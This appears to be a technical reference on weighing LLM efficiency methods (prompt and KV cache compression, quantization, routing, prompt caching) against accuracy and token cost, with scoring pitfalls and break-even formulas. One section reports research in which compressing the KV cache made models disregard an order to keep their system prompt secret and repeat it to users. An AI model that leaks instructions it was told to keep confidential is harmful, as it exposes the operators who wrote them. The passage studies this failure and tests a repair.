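# Judging language-model efficiency methods on accuracy and cost together

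## What efficiency methods change and how their results are scored

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue the text a user supplies. It processes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Companies that sell access to these models charge by the token, and they charge more for output tokens (the text the model generates) than for input tokens (the text a user sends). Large models are expensive to run, and many efficiency methods now aim to lower that cost by changing the model, its prompt or the program around it. Some shorten the prompt, some store the model's numbers less precisely, and some send easy questions to a smaller model.

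Any of these changes can also make the answers worse, so a user deciding whether to adopt one needs to know how it affects both answer quality and cost on the same questions. Both are harder to measure than they look, because the cost of a token depends on whether the model reads or writes it, and the usual scores for answers depend on more than whether the answers are right.

### How a model processes a request

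Suppose a user sends a prompt of 10,000 tokens and gets back an answer of 200. In the first phase, called prefill, the model processes all 10,000 prompt tokens in parallel in a single pass through its layers, which also produces the first token of the answer. In the second phase, called decode, the model adds each new token to the text and runs again to produce the next one. The remaining 199 tokens need 199 more passes, which can't run in parallel because each token depends on the ones before it.

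Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues (2023), in *Cheaply Evaluating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer APIs*, put this into a formula for the running time of a request with p input tokens and o output tokens:

time(p, o) = prefill time(p) + (o − 1) × q

Here q is the time for one decode pass. In tests of ten model designs on dedicated hardware, running time for any given prompt length rose almost exactly linearly with the number of output tokens. Prefill time grew roughly in proportion to prompt length, at least for long prompts.

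The straight line holds as long as the text is fairly short. At each layer, the model computes a "key" and a "value" for every token, two lists of numbers that it uses again when processing later tokens. The system stores them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. This cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the hardware has to read all of it at every decode step (*AnchorKV*, 2026). *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates that with 100,000 tokens of context, Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, requires reading 36 gigabytes of cache for each new token.

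Memory traffic is also the main reason output costs more than input. On every pass, the graphics processor (GPU) has to fetch the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. For a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights (16 gigabytes) on an Nvidia H100, the hardware figures that Erdil uses give about 5 milliseconds for fetching the weights and about 0.016 milliseconds for the arithmetic for one token. During prefill, thousands of tokens share one fetch, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. During decode, a request that runs alone gets one token per fetch, so the processor spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes prefill as compute-bound and decode as memory-bound, the standard terms for this difference.

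Providers reduce the problem by decoding for many users in one batch, so that one fetch of the weights serves all of them. But users want fast output, and the setups that provide it leave much of the hardware idle. For Llama 3 70B, Erdil estimates that decode uses about 17% of the processor's arithmetic capacity and prefill probably 50% or more, which would make an input token about three times cheaper than an output token. The gap in current list prices is wider, with output tokens priced at five times input tokens for both Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

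### The main kinds of efficiency method

Prompt compression shortens the input while trying to keep what the task needs. *Prompt Compression in the Wild* (Kummer, Jurkschat and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known family, LLMLingua. The original version runs a small language model over the prompt and deletes the tokens that are easy to predict, on the theory that they carry little information. Its successor, LLMLingua-2, uses a classifier to label each token as keep or delete. The compressed prompt can be ungrammatical and still work. "Soft" methods instead replace the text with a few trained vectors. *Compression Method Matters* (2026) cites reductions of up to 20 times for LLMLingua and up to 26 times for one soft method, "gist tokens". These figures cover only the prompt. In one test in *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), light compression lengthened the answers so much that total tokens went up.

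Retrieval leaves the documents unchanged and sends the model only the passages that seem relevant to the question. In *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026), prompts with the full documents averaged 247,754 input tokens, while two forms of retrieval used about 8,500. Memory systems apply the same idea to a long history of conversations. For example, *MemMachine* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) stores past conversations verbatim and fetches the relevant exchanges together with the neighboring ones. Its reported input token use is about 80% lower than that of Mem0, a competing system. The risk with retrieval is that the search misses the passage with the answer, so the model never sees it.

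KV cache compression works inside the model. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) sorts the techniques into eviction (dropping the entries for tokens that seem unimportant), merging (combining several entries into one) and quantization (storing each entry with fewer bits). In *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (2026), the full cache didn't always give the best answers, and the effect of compression on accuracy depended strongly on the type of task.

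Quantization can also apply to a model's weights. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) gives the example of a 14-billion-parameter model that shrinks from about 28 gigabytes to about 10 when its weights go from 16 bits to 4. The loss of accuracy is often small, but it varies with the test. Across the published results in that paper, 8-bit versions stayed within 0.77 points of the original on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The 4-bit versions lost 0.43 to 1.43 points on MMLU and up to about 4 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

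Neither quantization nor KV cache compression shortens the prompt, so a comparison that counts only tokens will show little or no saving from either, even when the model now fits on half the hardware.

Routing picks a model for each question so that cheap models answer the ones they can handle. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) collects published results, including those of RouteLLM, which cut costs by a factor of about 3.7 on the conversation benchmark MT Bench while keeping about 95% of GPT-4's score. On GSM8K, RouteLLM kept about 87% of GPT-4's score and saved less. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) is a common test for routing systems, and its pool for comparing performance and cost contains 13 leading models that differ widely in both.

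The last family of methods applies to reasoning models, which generate thinking tokens before the visible answer. Providers bill these tokens as output even when the user can't see them. Some models have a reasoning effort setting that controls how much they think; OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has five levels, from "low" to "max". *Concise-9B* (2026) reviews ways to build shorter thinking into a model or its surrounding program: training the model on its own shortest correct solutions, including length in the reward during training, cutting the thinking off at a fixed budget, or stopping once the intermediate answers agree with one another. Models often go on thinking after they have the answer, so some of the thinking can be removed. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measures this excess by cutting a chain of reasoning at successive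 points, checking the accuracy of the answer at each, and counting the thinking tokens that come after accuracy first peaks.

### Exact match, token F1 and the LLM judge

All of these methods require checking whether the answers are still good. For questions with short factual answers, the strictest common measure is exact match (EM), the share of answers identical to a reference answer after normalization. The usual normalization steps, listed in *BOS Summary* (2026), are to lowercase the text, remove punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapse extra spaces.

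Token F1 gives partial credit. After the same normalization, it compares the words of the answer with those of the reference. (The "tokens" here are ordinary words, not the units that providers bill for.) Precision P is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the answer. Recall R is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the reference. F1 is their harmonic mean:

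F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If nothing overlaps, F1 is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts.

Suppose the question is when a trip took place and the reference is "7 May 2023". The answer "May 7, 2023" has the same three words in another order, so its EM is 0 and its F1 is 1. "The trip happened on 7 May 2023" also has an EM of 0. Without the article it has six words, three of which are in the reference. Precision is 3/6, recall is 3/3, and F1 comes to 0.67. A few more answers show how loosely these numbers can follow the truth:

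| Answer | EM | Token F1 | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2023 | 1 | 1.00 | Yes |
| May 7, 2023 | 0 | 1.00 | Yes |
| The trip happened on 7 May 2023 | 0 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 2023-05-07 | 0 | 0.00 | Yes |
| May 2023 | 0 | 0.80 | Incomplete |
| 8 May 2023 | 0 | 0.67 | No |

The wrong date gets the same F1 as the correct sentence, and the answer that leaves out the day beats them both.

If an answer contains all r words of the reference and k other words, its F1 is 2r / (2r + k), so each extra word lowers the score even if it is accurate. The drop is largest when the reference is short. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) uses the reference "Sweden", for which "The country is Sweden" scores 0.40, or 0.50 if the scorer drops the article.

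The same paper reports this effect across a whole benchmark, LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations spread over many sessions. GPT-4o-mini answered with the conversation in its context, and only the instruction on how to answer changed. The average F1 was 18.7% with one instruction, 36.1% with another, and 52.9% with a third that asked for terse answers. The paper attributes the whole difference to the length of the answers. *Locomo-Plus* (2026), however, finds that EM and F1 peak when answers are about as long as the references, which average 5.18 tokens, and fall when answers are shorter or longer.

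An efficiency method that only makes a model's answers shorter can raise its F1 without making any more of them correct. Shorter answers also use fewer output tokens, so the method will then appear to improve both quality and cost. A method that makes answers longer can lower F1 even if every answer is still correct.

The common alternative is an LLM judge, a language model that marks answers right or wrong. The judge is given the question, the reference answer and the answer to be marked, with instructions to accept any wording that means the same as the reference. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared EM, F1 and LLM judges with human verdicts on 1,288 answers from eight models. The average correlation was 0.22 for EM, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best of three judges. The weakest judge, a much smaller model, reached 0.65.

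The choice of measure can change which model scores higher. On the benchmark HotpotQA, Ho and colleagues found that the small model Mistral 7B outscored the larger, related model Mixtral 8x7B on EM (14.8 to 7.1) and F1 (32.2 to 26.1), but Mixtral scored higher with their best judge (84.6 to 75.5). The judge's ranking is much more believable, because EM and F1 tracked the human verdicts so poorly.

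Judges can be too generous or too strict. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which tests a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy, the judge gave an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, while human raters gave 1.24. The two agreed on individual answers only slightly more often than chance. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the judge agreed with human raters on legal questions 88.3% of the time and was nearly always too strict when it disagreed. It rejected correct answers in 10.8% of cases and accepted wrong ones in 0.9%. It is sensible to have people check a sample of the judge's marks and to use the same judge for every method in a comparison.

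Scores from different measures don't belong in the same table column. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports token F1 and judge-scored accuracy for the same set of answers, and the two differ by 27.5 points.

### A running example

Even when the score is reliable, the most accurate method may not be the most efficient. *Hippocampus* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared six memory systems on F1, tokens per query and response time, and none did well on all three. The rest of this reference uses an invented case with small, round numbers to make this trade-off easier to follow.

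A team has 1,000 questions about a collection of documents and three ways to answer them with the same model. "Full context" puts all the relevant documents into the prompt. "Retrieval" sends only a few passages. "Compression" shortens the documents before sending them, and the model happens to give longer answers. We assume for now that the marking has no errors.

| Method | Correct answers | Input tokens per question | Output tokens per question | Total tokens for 1,000 questions |
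|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 800 (80%) | 10,000 | 200 | 10.2 million |
| Retrieval | 760 (76%) | 1,500 | 200 | 1.7 million |
| Compression | 780 (78%) | 4,000 | 600 | 4.6 million |

Full context is the most accurate method, followed by compression and then retrieval. It also uses the most total tokens, while compression uses a little under half as many and retrieval a sixth. No method matches or beats another on both accuracy and total tokens, so all three are on what economists call the Pareto frontier, and the team can't choose among them from the table alone.

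## Savings in one place that add cost in another

In the running example, compression cut the prompt from 10,000 tokens to 4,000, while the answers grew from 200 tokens to 600. The bill fell by less than the 60% cut in prompt length, because the answers were longer and output tokens cost more than input tokens. If the original prompt had been shorter, or the new answers longer, the bill could have gone up.

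Papers on prompt compression usually leave out output length. *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration* (Johnson and Lee, 2026) lists nine earlier papers on compression and related ways of cutting costs, none of which measured how many output tokens the models generated. Papers on KV cache compression and quantization also tend to report memory saved or tokens per second rather than output length, which affects how long a user waits for a complete answer.

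### When a shorter prompt lowers the bill

Suppose a prompt has I input tokens, the answer has O output tokens, and an output token costs ρ times as much as an input token. If we count in units of the price of one input token, the request costs I + ρO. Now a compressor keeps a fraction r of the prompt, and the length of the answer changes by a factor g. The request costs rI + gρO, so compression saves money only if

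rI + gρO < I + ρO

which rearranges to

g < 1 + (1 − r)I / (ρO)

The right-hand side is the break-even limit, the ratio of new to old answer length at which the saving is gone. If the prompt has 2,000 tokens, the answer has 300, output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, and the compressor keeps half the prompt, the limit is 1 + 1,000/1,500, or about 1.67. The answer can therefore grow by up to two thirds before compression stops saving money. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 500, the limit drops to 1.2.

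| Case (ρ = 5) | I | O | r | Limit on output growth | Saving if output stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 10,000 | 200 | 0.4 | 7.00 | 55% |
| Long prompt, short answer | 2,000 | 300 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 29% |
| Shorter prompt, longer answer | 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 14% |
| Average request in Johnson and Lee's trial | 107 | 916 | 0.5 | 1.01 | 1% |

Whether compression saves money depends mostly on the ratio of input to output. In the running example the output tripled, well under the limit of 7, so compression still saves 36% at these prices. A system that sends short instructions and gets long answers saves almost nothing by compressing the instructions, and a 2% increase in answer length cancels the savings.

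Two practical corrections lower the limit. First, if running the compressor costs as much as c input tokens per request, (1 − r)I in the formula becomes (1 − r)I − c. Second, r has to be the fraction the compressor actually kept, which can differ from the target. Kummer and colleagues found that the original LLMLingua misses its target by more than 0.15 on prompts above 8,000 tokens, while LLMLingua-2 stays close to it. If a user asks for 0.5 and gets 0.65, the limit in the 2,000-token case falls from 1.67 to 1.47.

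### How much the output really grows

Shortening a prompt can make the answer much longer. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (Johnson, 2026) reports on 28,421 successful requests to commercial models. The prompts came from five sets of coding, math and knowledge questions, and Johnson kept 100%, 70%, 50% or 30% of each one. The detailed results cover two models. When Johnson kept only 30% of each prompt, DeepSeek-Chat's average answer grew from 21 tokens to 798, a factor of 38. GPT-4o-mini's average stayed between 20 and 39 tokens at every setting.

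Across the sample, the share of tasks passed also fell, from 26% with full prompts to 1.5% when 70% of the prompt remained and 0.2% when 30% remained. The savings were therefore not worthwhile, even where the output stayed short.

Johnson then tried to repeat the result and got the opposite. In a small pilot on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, DeepSeek's answers shrank from 123 tokens to 68. *Compression Method Matters*, the follow-up paper, attributes most of the conflict to the prompts. Johnson's compressor kept only the first part of the text. In MBPP, another set of Python problems, each prompt opens with a general request and states the actual task in the middle, so after the cut the model gets little more than "Write a Python function to solve". HumanEval prompts begin with the function's name and inputs, so the beginning alone still gives the model some idea of what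 to write. MBPP problems made up 73% of the original study's sample, but the pilot didn't include any.

The follow-up tested the sets of problems separately, with 50 prompts for each combination of model, problem set and setting. When 30% of the prompt remained, DeepSeek's output changed as follows:

| Problem set | Output tokens, full prompt | Output tokens, 30% of prompt | Growth | Tasks passed |
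|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 18 | 1,020 | 56× | 56% → 2% |
| GSM8K | 60 | 684 | 11× | 72% → 19% |
| HumanEval | 25 | 131 | 5× | 65% → 12% |

HumanEval answers got longer here but shorter in the pilot. The pilot used only ten prompts, and its instructions produced much longer baseline answers, which makes any growth look smaller. In the table, by contrast, one baseline is only 18 tokens, so even an ordinary paragraph is a large multiple of it. However, Johnson stopped every answer at 1,024 tokens, and most MBPP answers reached that limit, so they would have been longer without it.

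Output growth also varied by model, averaging 18-fold for DeepSeek, 4.8-fold for Mistral-Large and 1.9-fold for GPT-4o-mini across the three problem sets. Even the smallest of these increases exceeds the break-even limit for such short prompts, which is about 1.2 at ρ = 5 for a 30-token MBPP prompt with an 18-token answer.

Some numbers in the follow-up can't be right. It reports that GPT-4o-mini passed 75% of MBPP tasks with 30% of the prompt, but it also says that the cut removes the task, and no model can write the correct function without knowing what it should do. The original study's pass rate of 0.2% is much easier to believe. The follow-up's standard deviation of 98.7 tokens for output length is also impossible, because with a ceiling of 1,024 tokens and a mean of 1,020 it can't exceed about 61. The explanation that a model tends to ramble when it has lost its instructions is plausible,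 but the exact multiples deserve little weight.

Johnson wrote both studies alone and was first author on the trial with Lee, so the three aren't independent evidence. Johnson works at Plexor Labs, which the first study describes as a non-commercial research group whose work may later lead to products.

### A randomized trial on real instructions

Johnson and Lee's trial has the strongest design of the three. They took 1,199 instructions that AI agents had written for one another in a working system, and fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. They then randomly assigned each instruction to one of six groups and sent it to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. They left the text whole in one group and shortened it evenly throughout in three. In the "adaptive" group they cut more from the repetitive parts, and in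 the "recency" group they cut more from the beginning than from the end.

| Group | Input tokens | Output tokens | Change in cost | Similarity to the uncompressed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 107 | 916 | | |
| Light (keep 80%) | 88 | 788 | −14.1% | 0.76 |
| Moderate (keep 50%) | 61 | 664 | −27.9% | 0.72 |
| Aggressive (keep 20%) | 40 | 946 | +1.8% | 0.62 |
| Adaptive | 74 | 786 | −14.5% | 0.76 |
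| Recency | 65 | 704 | −23.5% | 0.73 |

At the trial's prices, about 96% of the 27.9% saving from moderate compression came from shorter answers, and only about 4% from the shorter prompt. By the formula, halving a 107-token prompt can save only about 1% when the answer has 916 tokens. If users want shorter answers, asking for them is simpler than compressing the prompt.

The trial didn't check whether the shorter answers were correct. It scored how similar each one was in meaning to the answer to the full prompt. Johnson and Lee had decided to count an answer as preserved if it scored at least 0.85, and only 13% of the answers in the moderate group did. They had also hoped to find a setting that saved at least 30% with an average similarity of 0.85 or more, but no group came close.

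The trial's account ran out of credit, and 841 of the 1,199 requests failed. Of the 400 shortest instructions, 277 succeeded, compared with only 6 of the 398 longest. Compression can help most with long prompts, so the trial provides very little evidence about the most important case. The sample of about 60 answers per group is also small given how much their lengths vary. For the aggressive group, the 95% interval for output growth runs from 0.70 to 1.44, so the true effect on cost could easily be a large saving or a large loss instead of the measured 1.8% rise.

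Like the earlier studies, the trial shortened text by plain truncation. Johnson and Lee's code included LLMLingua-2, but they didn't use it for this run.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, tested six compressors, including three from the LLMLingua family, mostly set to remove half of the text. On 1,000 question-answering tasks, the average answer length barely changed, going from 56.8 words to 58.0 for GPT-3.5-turbo, from 74.9 to 76.0 for GPT-4o-mini, and from 124.6 to 121.8 for Claude 3 Haiku. Even deleting half the words at random changed the length by less than 6%.

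These models are old now, and the tasks were mostly questions with fairly short answers. Still, the contrast with DeepSeek's 56-fold growth is large, most likely because the methods remove different parts of the prompt. A compressor that drops words throughout a text usually leaves enough for the model to work out what to do, while cutting off the end of a prompt can remove the task completely. For ordinary use of LLMLingua-style tools at moderate settings, a change of a few percent in output length is a better first guess than a large increase. A team can check this guess by counting output tokens on a sample of its own prompts.

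### What compression does to answers and waiting time

Compressing a prompt can make the answers worse even when it doesn't make them longer. Kummer and colleagues used LLMLingua-2 to shorten prompts from LongBench, a collection of tasks with long texts, from an average of 10,300 tokens to 3,000. Models still summarized well, in some cases with less than a fifth of the original text, but they did badly on tasks that depend on the structure of the text. When they had to find a numbered passage, accuracy for some models fell below 50% because the compressor had removed the numbering. When they had to classify questions by following a few examples, performance fell by up to 52%.

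Compression sometimes raised scores. Mistral 7B could read only about 8,000 tokens, so the longest prompts lost part of their text unless they were compressed. Zhang and colleagues also found that moderate compression improved results on long texts, while on short texts the scores fell steadily as they removed more. On GSM8K, accuracy dropped from 34% with the full prompt to 30% with LLMLingua and 22% with LLMLingua-2.

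People also checked the answers for made-up statements. For short questions, the share of answers with at least one such statement rose from 18% to between 20% and 28%, depending on the compressor. The paper concludes that every method increases the problem, but its results for long texts are more mixed, with all three LLMLingua methods below the full prompt's rate of 33%.

The compressor also takes time to run. For a 48,000-token prompt on an Nvidia A100, a data-center GPU, Kummer and colleagues measured up to 21 seconds for LLMLingua and under 3 seconds for LLMLingua-2. An older consumer card took about three times as long as the A100 on a 4,000-token prompt. The compressor needs its own memory as well. For prompts up to 8,000 tokens, LLMLingua needs between 12.5 and 16.5 gigabytes, more than many consumer cards have.

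Whether the user gets an answer sooner depends heavily on the software that runs the main model. With Hugging Face Transformers, a general-purpose library, Mistral 7B produced the first token of its answer three to four times sooner when prompts above 2,000 tokens were strongly compressed. With vLLM, software built for serving models efficiently, most of that gain disappeared, and compression usually made the wait longer on prompts up to 4,000 tokens. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B produced its first token up to 1.4 times sooner on vLLM, with the largest gain at 16,000 tokens. On OpenAI's commercial service, compression gave no reliable speedup, and with long prompts the first token often took more than twice as long to arrive.

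All of these figures are for the first token, the measure most favorable to compression. Compression shortens prefill but leaves decode about as slow as before, so the relative gain shrinks as the answer gets longer. A team that uses a commercial model should therefore judge compression by the bill and the quality of the answers, and not expect it to save time.

### KV cache compression and the length of the answer

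Compressing the KV cache reduces the data the hardware must read at each decode step, and papers usually report the result as throughput. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 40 such methods in *Rethinking Key-Value Cache Compression Techniques for Large Language Model Serving* and tested four. They identify two habits that make the published gains look better than those a user would get.

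Most papers that measured the speed of cache compression used the Transformers library, and they often left out two techniques that are standard in production. FlashAttention calculates how much each earlier token matters without storing the full table of scores. PagedAttention divides the cache into fixed-size blocks to avoid wasting memory. Both already remove much of the inefficiency that compressing the cache would otherwise reduce.

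Methods that compress the key-value cache often work poorly with FlashAttention and PagedAttention. H2O, for example, decides which tokens to drop by adding up their attention scores, but FlashAttention doesn't keep those scores, so the system has to calculate them again. PagedAttention normally assumes that the cache only grows, but methods that drop tokens sometimes shrink it. Many quantization methods keep the most recent tokens at full precision, so the system has to manage both full-precision and quantized blocks.

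Gao and colleagues measured speed relative to an uncompressed cache, where 1.00 means no change:

| Method | How it works | Prefill, 1 GPU | Decode, 1 GPU | Decode, 2 GPUs | Decode, 4 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIVI | Stores entries with fewer bits | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| GEAR | Fewer bits, plus error correction | 0.86 | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| H2O | Drops tokens with low attention scores | 0.58 | 1.34 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
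| StreamingLLM | Keeps the first and most recent tokens | 0.95 | 1.34 | 1.01 | 0.97 |

The original H2O paper reported decode gains of up to 29 times. In tests by Gao and colleagues, H2O's highest gain was 1.34 times on one GPU, and prefill took nearly twice as long. Most methods slowed decode when the model was spread over several GPUs, probably because each GPU then had less memory traffic to begin with. The two methods that drop tokens kept their advantage when long texts and many simultaneous users made the cache very large, and Gao and colleagues recommend compression for those heavy loads.

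A typical speed test makes every system generate the same number of tokens. This makes time per token easy to compare, but it hides any change in how many tokens the model would have generated on its own. If decoding becomes 1.34 times faster per token but the answer becomes 1.5 times longer, decoding takes about 12% longer overall.

Gao and colleagues ran 1,000 real user requests through Llama 3.1 8B with and without compression to see how often compression changed the length of the answers. With compression, 21% to 27% of the answers were at least 1.5 times as long, and 7% to 17% were at most half as long.

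This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model picks its words partly at random and answers to the same request vary in length even without compression. The researchers tested this by slightly raising or lowering the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, without compressing anything. Between 28% and 31% of the answers were then at least one and a half times as long, a larger share than with compression. However, 21% were at most half as long, which is also a larger share than with compression. This suggests that compression does make answers longer on average, but the numbers fit a modest increase better than a large one.

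The paper also has a table in which answers grow by an average factor of 1.55 to 1.76. The researchers picked the 200 requests behind those averages because their answers had become longer, so the averages don't represent requests in general. The test of total waiting time, with one request at a time, is more useful. Compression brought only small gains in that test, and with GEAR the slowest answers took longer than without compression.

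### Instructions that disappear from the cache

An average score can also hide how a smaller cache affects a particular prompt. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested five methods that drop tokens, using Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Their 541 prompts came from a version of IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing in a certain language. As the cache shrank, the models stopped following some instructions much earlier than others.

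One example comes from a test on system prompts, the text a company puts before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Each prompt began with an order to keep the instructions secret and then gave the instructions themselves. The researchers compressed the cache for this text and asked the models to repeat everything they had been told. With a full cache, the models mostly refused. With a smaller one, they still followed the main instructions quite well but ignored the order to keep them secret, and repeated them to the user. At very high compression the leaks became less complete, because the models had lost much of the text they would have leaked.

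The main cause was that several methods removed far more of the secrecy order than of the instructions after it. When Chen and colleagues put the secrecy order last, the methods preserved it better, but the main instructions suffered. StreamingLLM and SnapKV had the strongest bias. K-Norm cut both parts almost equally but still did badly because it often dropped the wrong words within each part.

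Chen and colleagues tried a simple repair, which is to give each part of the prompt the same share of the cuts. If the two parts have n₁ and n₂ tokens and the method keeps b₁ and b₂ of them, the rule is

b₁/n₁ = b₂/n₂

The repair's score is the average of the gain in following the main instructions and the drop in leaked text, each on a scale from 0 to 1. With 40% to 70% of the cache removed, StreamingLLM improved by 0.22 on Llama and 0.18 on Qwen. SnapKV gained about 0.05 on both, and H2O gained 0.02 or less. Manually marking the key words of the secrecy instruction to stay in the cache also helped, but this requires knowing in advance which words matter.

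Testing cache compression only on single questions would miss this problem. A company's real prompts often contain a dozen rules, so it is sensible to check separately whether the model follows each one at the compression level the company plans to use.

### When quantization makes a model think longer

Quantization, like cache compression, can lose its savings if the model's answers get longer. If a quantized model generates tokens s times faster but its answers are g times as long, decoding takes g/s times as long, so the method saves time only if g is smaller than s. Faster generation doesn't lower the bill for a customer who pays by the token, and longer answers raise it unless the provider charges less per token for the quantized model.

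Lower precision is a particular concern for reasoning models because they generate thousands of thinking tokens, over which small errors could build up and lead the model to take unnecessary steps. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested this on open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, using math, science and programming problems and allowing up to 32,768 tokens per answer.

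In one study of quantization, models that lost little accuracy also didn't produce longer output, and this was true of most settings people use in practice. Storing the weights and intermediate results in 8 bits had almost no effect on accuracy, and 4-bit weights or a 4-bit cache usually lowered it by about a point or less with the best algorithm. Output grew longer with more aggressive quantization, mainly in the smaller models.

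Accuracy dropped sharply between 4-bit and 3-bit weights. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 48.7% over five benchmarks at its original 16-bit precision. It lost 1.4 points with 4-bit weights and the better of two algorithms, and 10.7 points with 3-bit weights. At 3 bits, users may get longer answers as well as more wrong ones.

A claim that a 3-bit cache works means little without the name of the algorithm and the model. At full precision, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 94.6% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of math problems of mixed difficulty. With a 3-bit cache, it solved 91.2% using a method based on KVQuant, but 0.4% using QuaRot, which the researchers otherwise recommend for the cache.

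Models lost up to four times as much accuracy on hard competition problems as on grade-school math, so testing only on easy questions can make a setting look safe when it isn't. QwQ, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning (training by reward), lost more accuracy than models trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model.

When a reasoning model produces too much reasoning, a common remedy is a length penalty during training. Liu and colleagues treat this as separate from quantization, since the penalty reduces the number of tokens and quantization reduces the cost of each one. A team can use both, but it should then measure accuracy and output length again on problems as hard as the ones its users bring.

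## From token counts to money

The running example compared three methods by total tokens, which ignores that output tokens cost more than input tokens. Many providers also charge a separate price for cached input, which is input they have kept after processing it for an earlier request. Pricing a method therefore requires separate counts of uncached input, cached input and output tokens, and the cheapest method can depend on how the provider handles repeated text.

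### The cost formula

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniStepBench*, a benchmark of 233 tasks for AI agents, use a formula that covers all of these prices. For one request it comes to

cost = (uU + rR + wW + oO) / 1,000,000

The capital letters are token counts: U for uncached input, R for input read from the cache, W for input written to the cache, and O for output, including thinking tokens. The lowercase letters are the matching prices in dollars per million tokens. If a provider lists no separate price for cache reads or writes, Liu and colleagues price those tokens as ordinary input.

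They also report the sum of the four counts, which is a poor measure of cost for agents that reread long texts many times. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million cached input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, so one output token costs as much as 200 cached input tokens.

Suppose the team in the running example pays $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, which is what Anthropic charges for its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. With nothing cached, the costs are:

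| Method | Correct answers | Input cost per question | Output cost per question | Total per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 80% | $0.0100 | $0.0010 | $0.0110 |
| Retrieval | 76% | $0.0015 | $0.0010 | $0.0025 |
| Compression | 78% | $0.0040 | $0.0030 | $0.0070 |

The methods rank in the same order by cost as by total tokens, but the gaps are smaller. Full context uses six times as many tokens as retrieval but costs 4.4 times as much. All three methods are still on the Pareto frontier.

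Some price changes affect the cost of every method by the same proportion, so they can't change which method is cheapest. For example, Anthropic's rate card for Claude Fable 5.1 lists a 50% discount on all prices for batch processing, which suits work that isn't urgent, and a 10% surcharge for processing done only in the United States. A discount on only one kind of token, however, can change which method is cheapest.

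Prices also go out of date quickly. Anthropic cut the price of its Fable model from $10 and $50 to $8 and $40 between versions 5.1 and 5.2. If a paper lists the four token counts separately, readers can recalculate the costs at current prices, but they can't do so from a total in tokens or dollars. HAL, a leaderboard for AI agents, plots separate frontiers for tokens and dollars.

### What caching does to the running example

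When a provider caches a prompt, it keeps the KV cache for the beginning of the text. If a later request begins with exactly the same tokens, the model can skip prefill for that part. The match ends at the first token that differs, so the documents have to come first, in a fixed order, followed by the question. The model still uses the whole text, so caching shouldn't affect its accuracy.

Anthropic charges a tenth of the input price to read from the cache on most of its models, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5, and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.1. Writing to the cache costs 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes, or twice the input price to store it for an hour.

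Suppose all 1,000 questions in the running example concern the same 10,000 tokens of documents. At a tenth of the price, the input for full context costs $0.001 per question instead of $0.010, and the total falls from $0.011 to $0.002. Full context is now both the cheapest and the most accurate method, so the other two drop off the Pareto frontier. A team that compared only token counts would still pass it over, because it uses six times as many tokens as retrieval.

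Caching helps the other two methods less. Retrieval sends different passages for each question, so there is little text to reuse. A compressor that ignores the question could shorten the documents once and cache the result, which would lower the cost to $0.0034. Full context would still be cheaper, because $0.003 of that pays for compression's longer answers.

The figure of $0.002 leaves out the cost of writing the documents to the cache in the first place. If k questions share the same documents and arrive before the cache expires, the average cost per question is

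$0.002 + $0.0115 / k

With one question per set of documents, full context with caching costs $0.0135, 23% more than without caching. Its cost per question falls to retrieval's $0.0025 at 23 questions and is lower beyond that. With the one-hour cache, the break-even point is 38 questions. At Fable 5.2's prices, full context with caching costs $0.010 per question and retrieval costs $0.020. Full context then breaks even at about ten questions if writing to the cache costs 1.25 times the input price.

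A benchmark that gives each question its own documents will therefore favor retrieval, but full context may work out better for a company whose staff keep asking about the same handbook. To tell which method is cheaper, the team has to know how often and how quickly its users return to the same text.

### How the server's cache can reverse a ranking

Caching matters even more for agents, which call a model many times and resend the whole history with each call. An agent can try to save money by dropping the thinking tokens from earlier calls, since it has already acted on them. *Think or Remember* (Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues, November 2026) shows that this can lower or raise the cost, depending on what the server stores.

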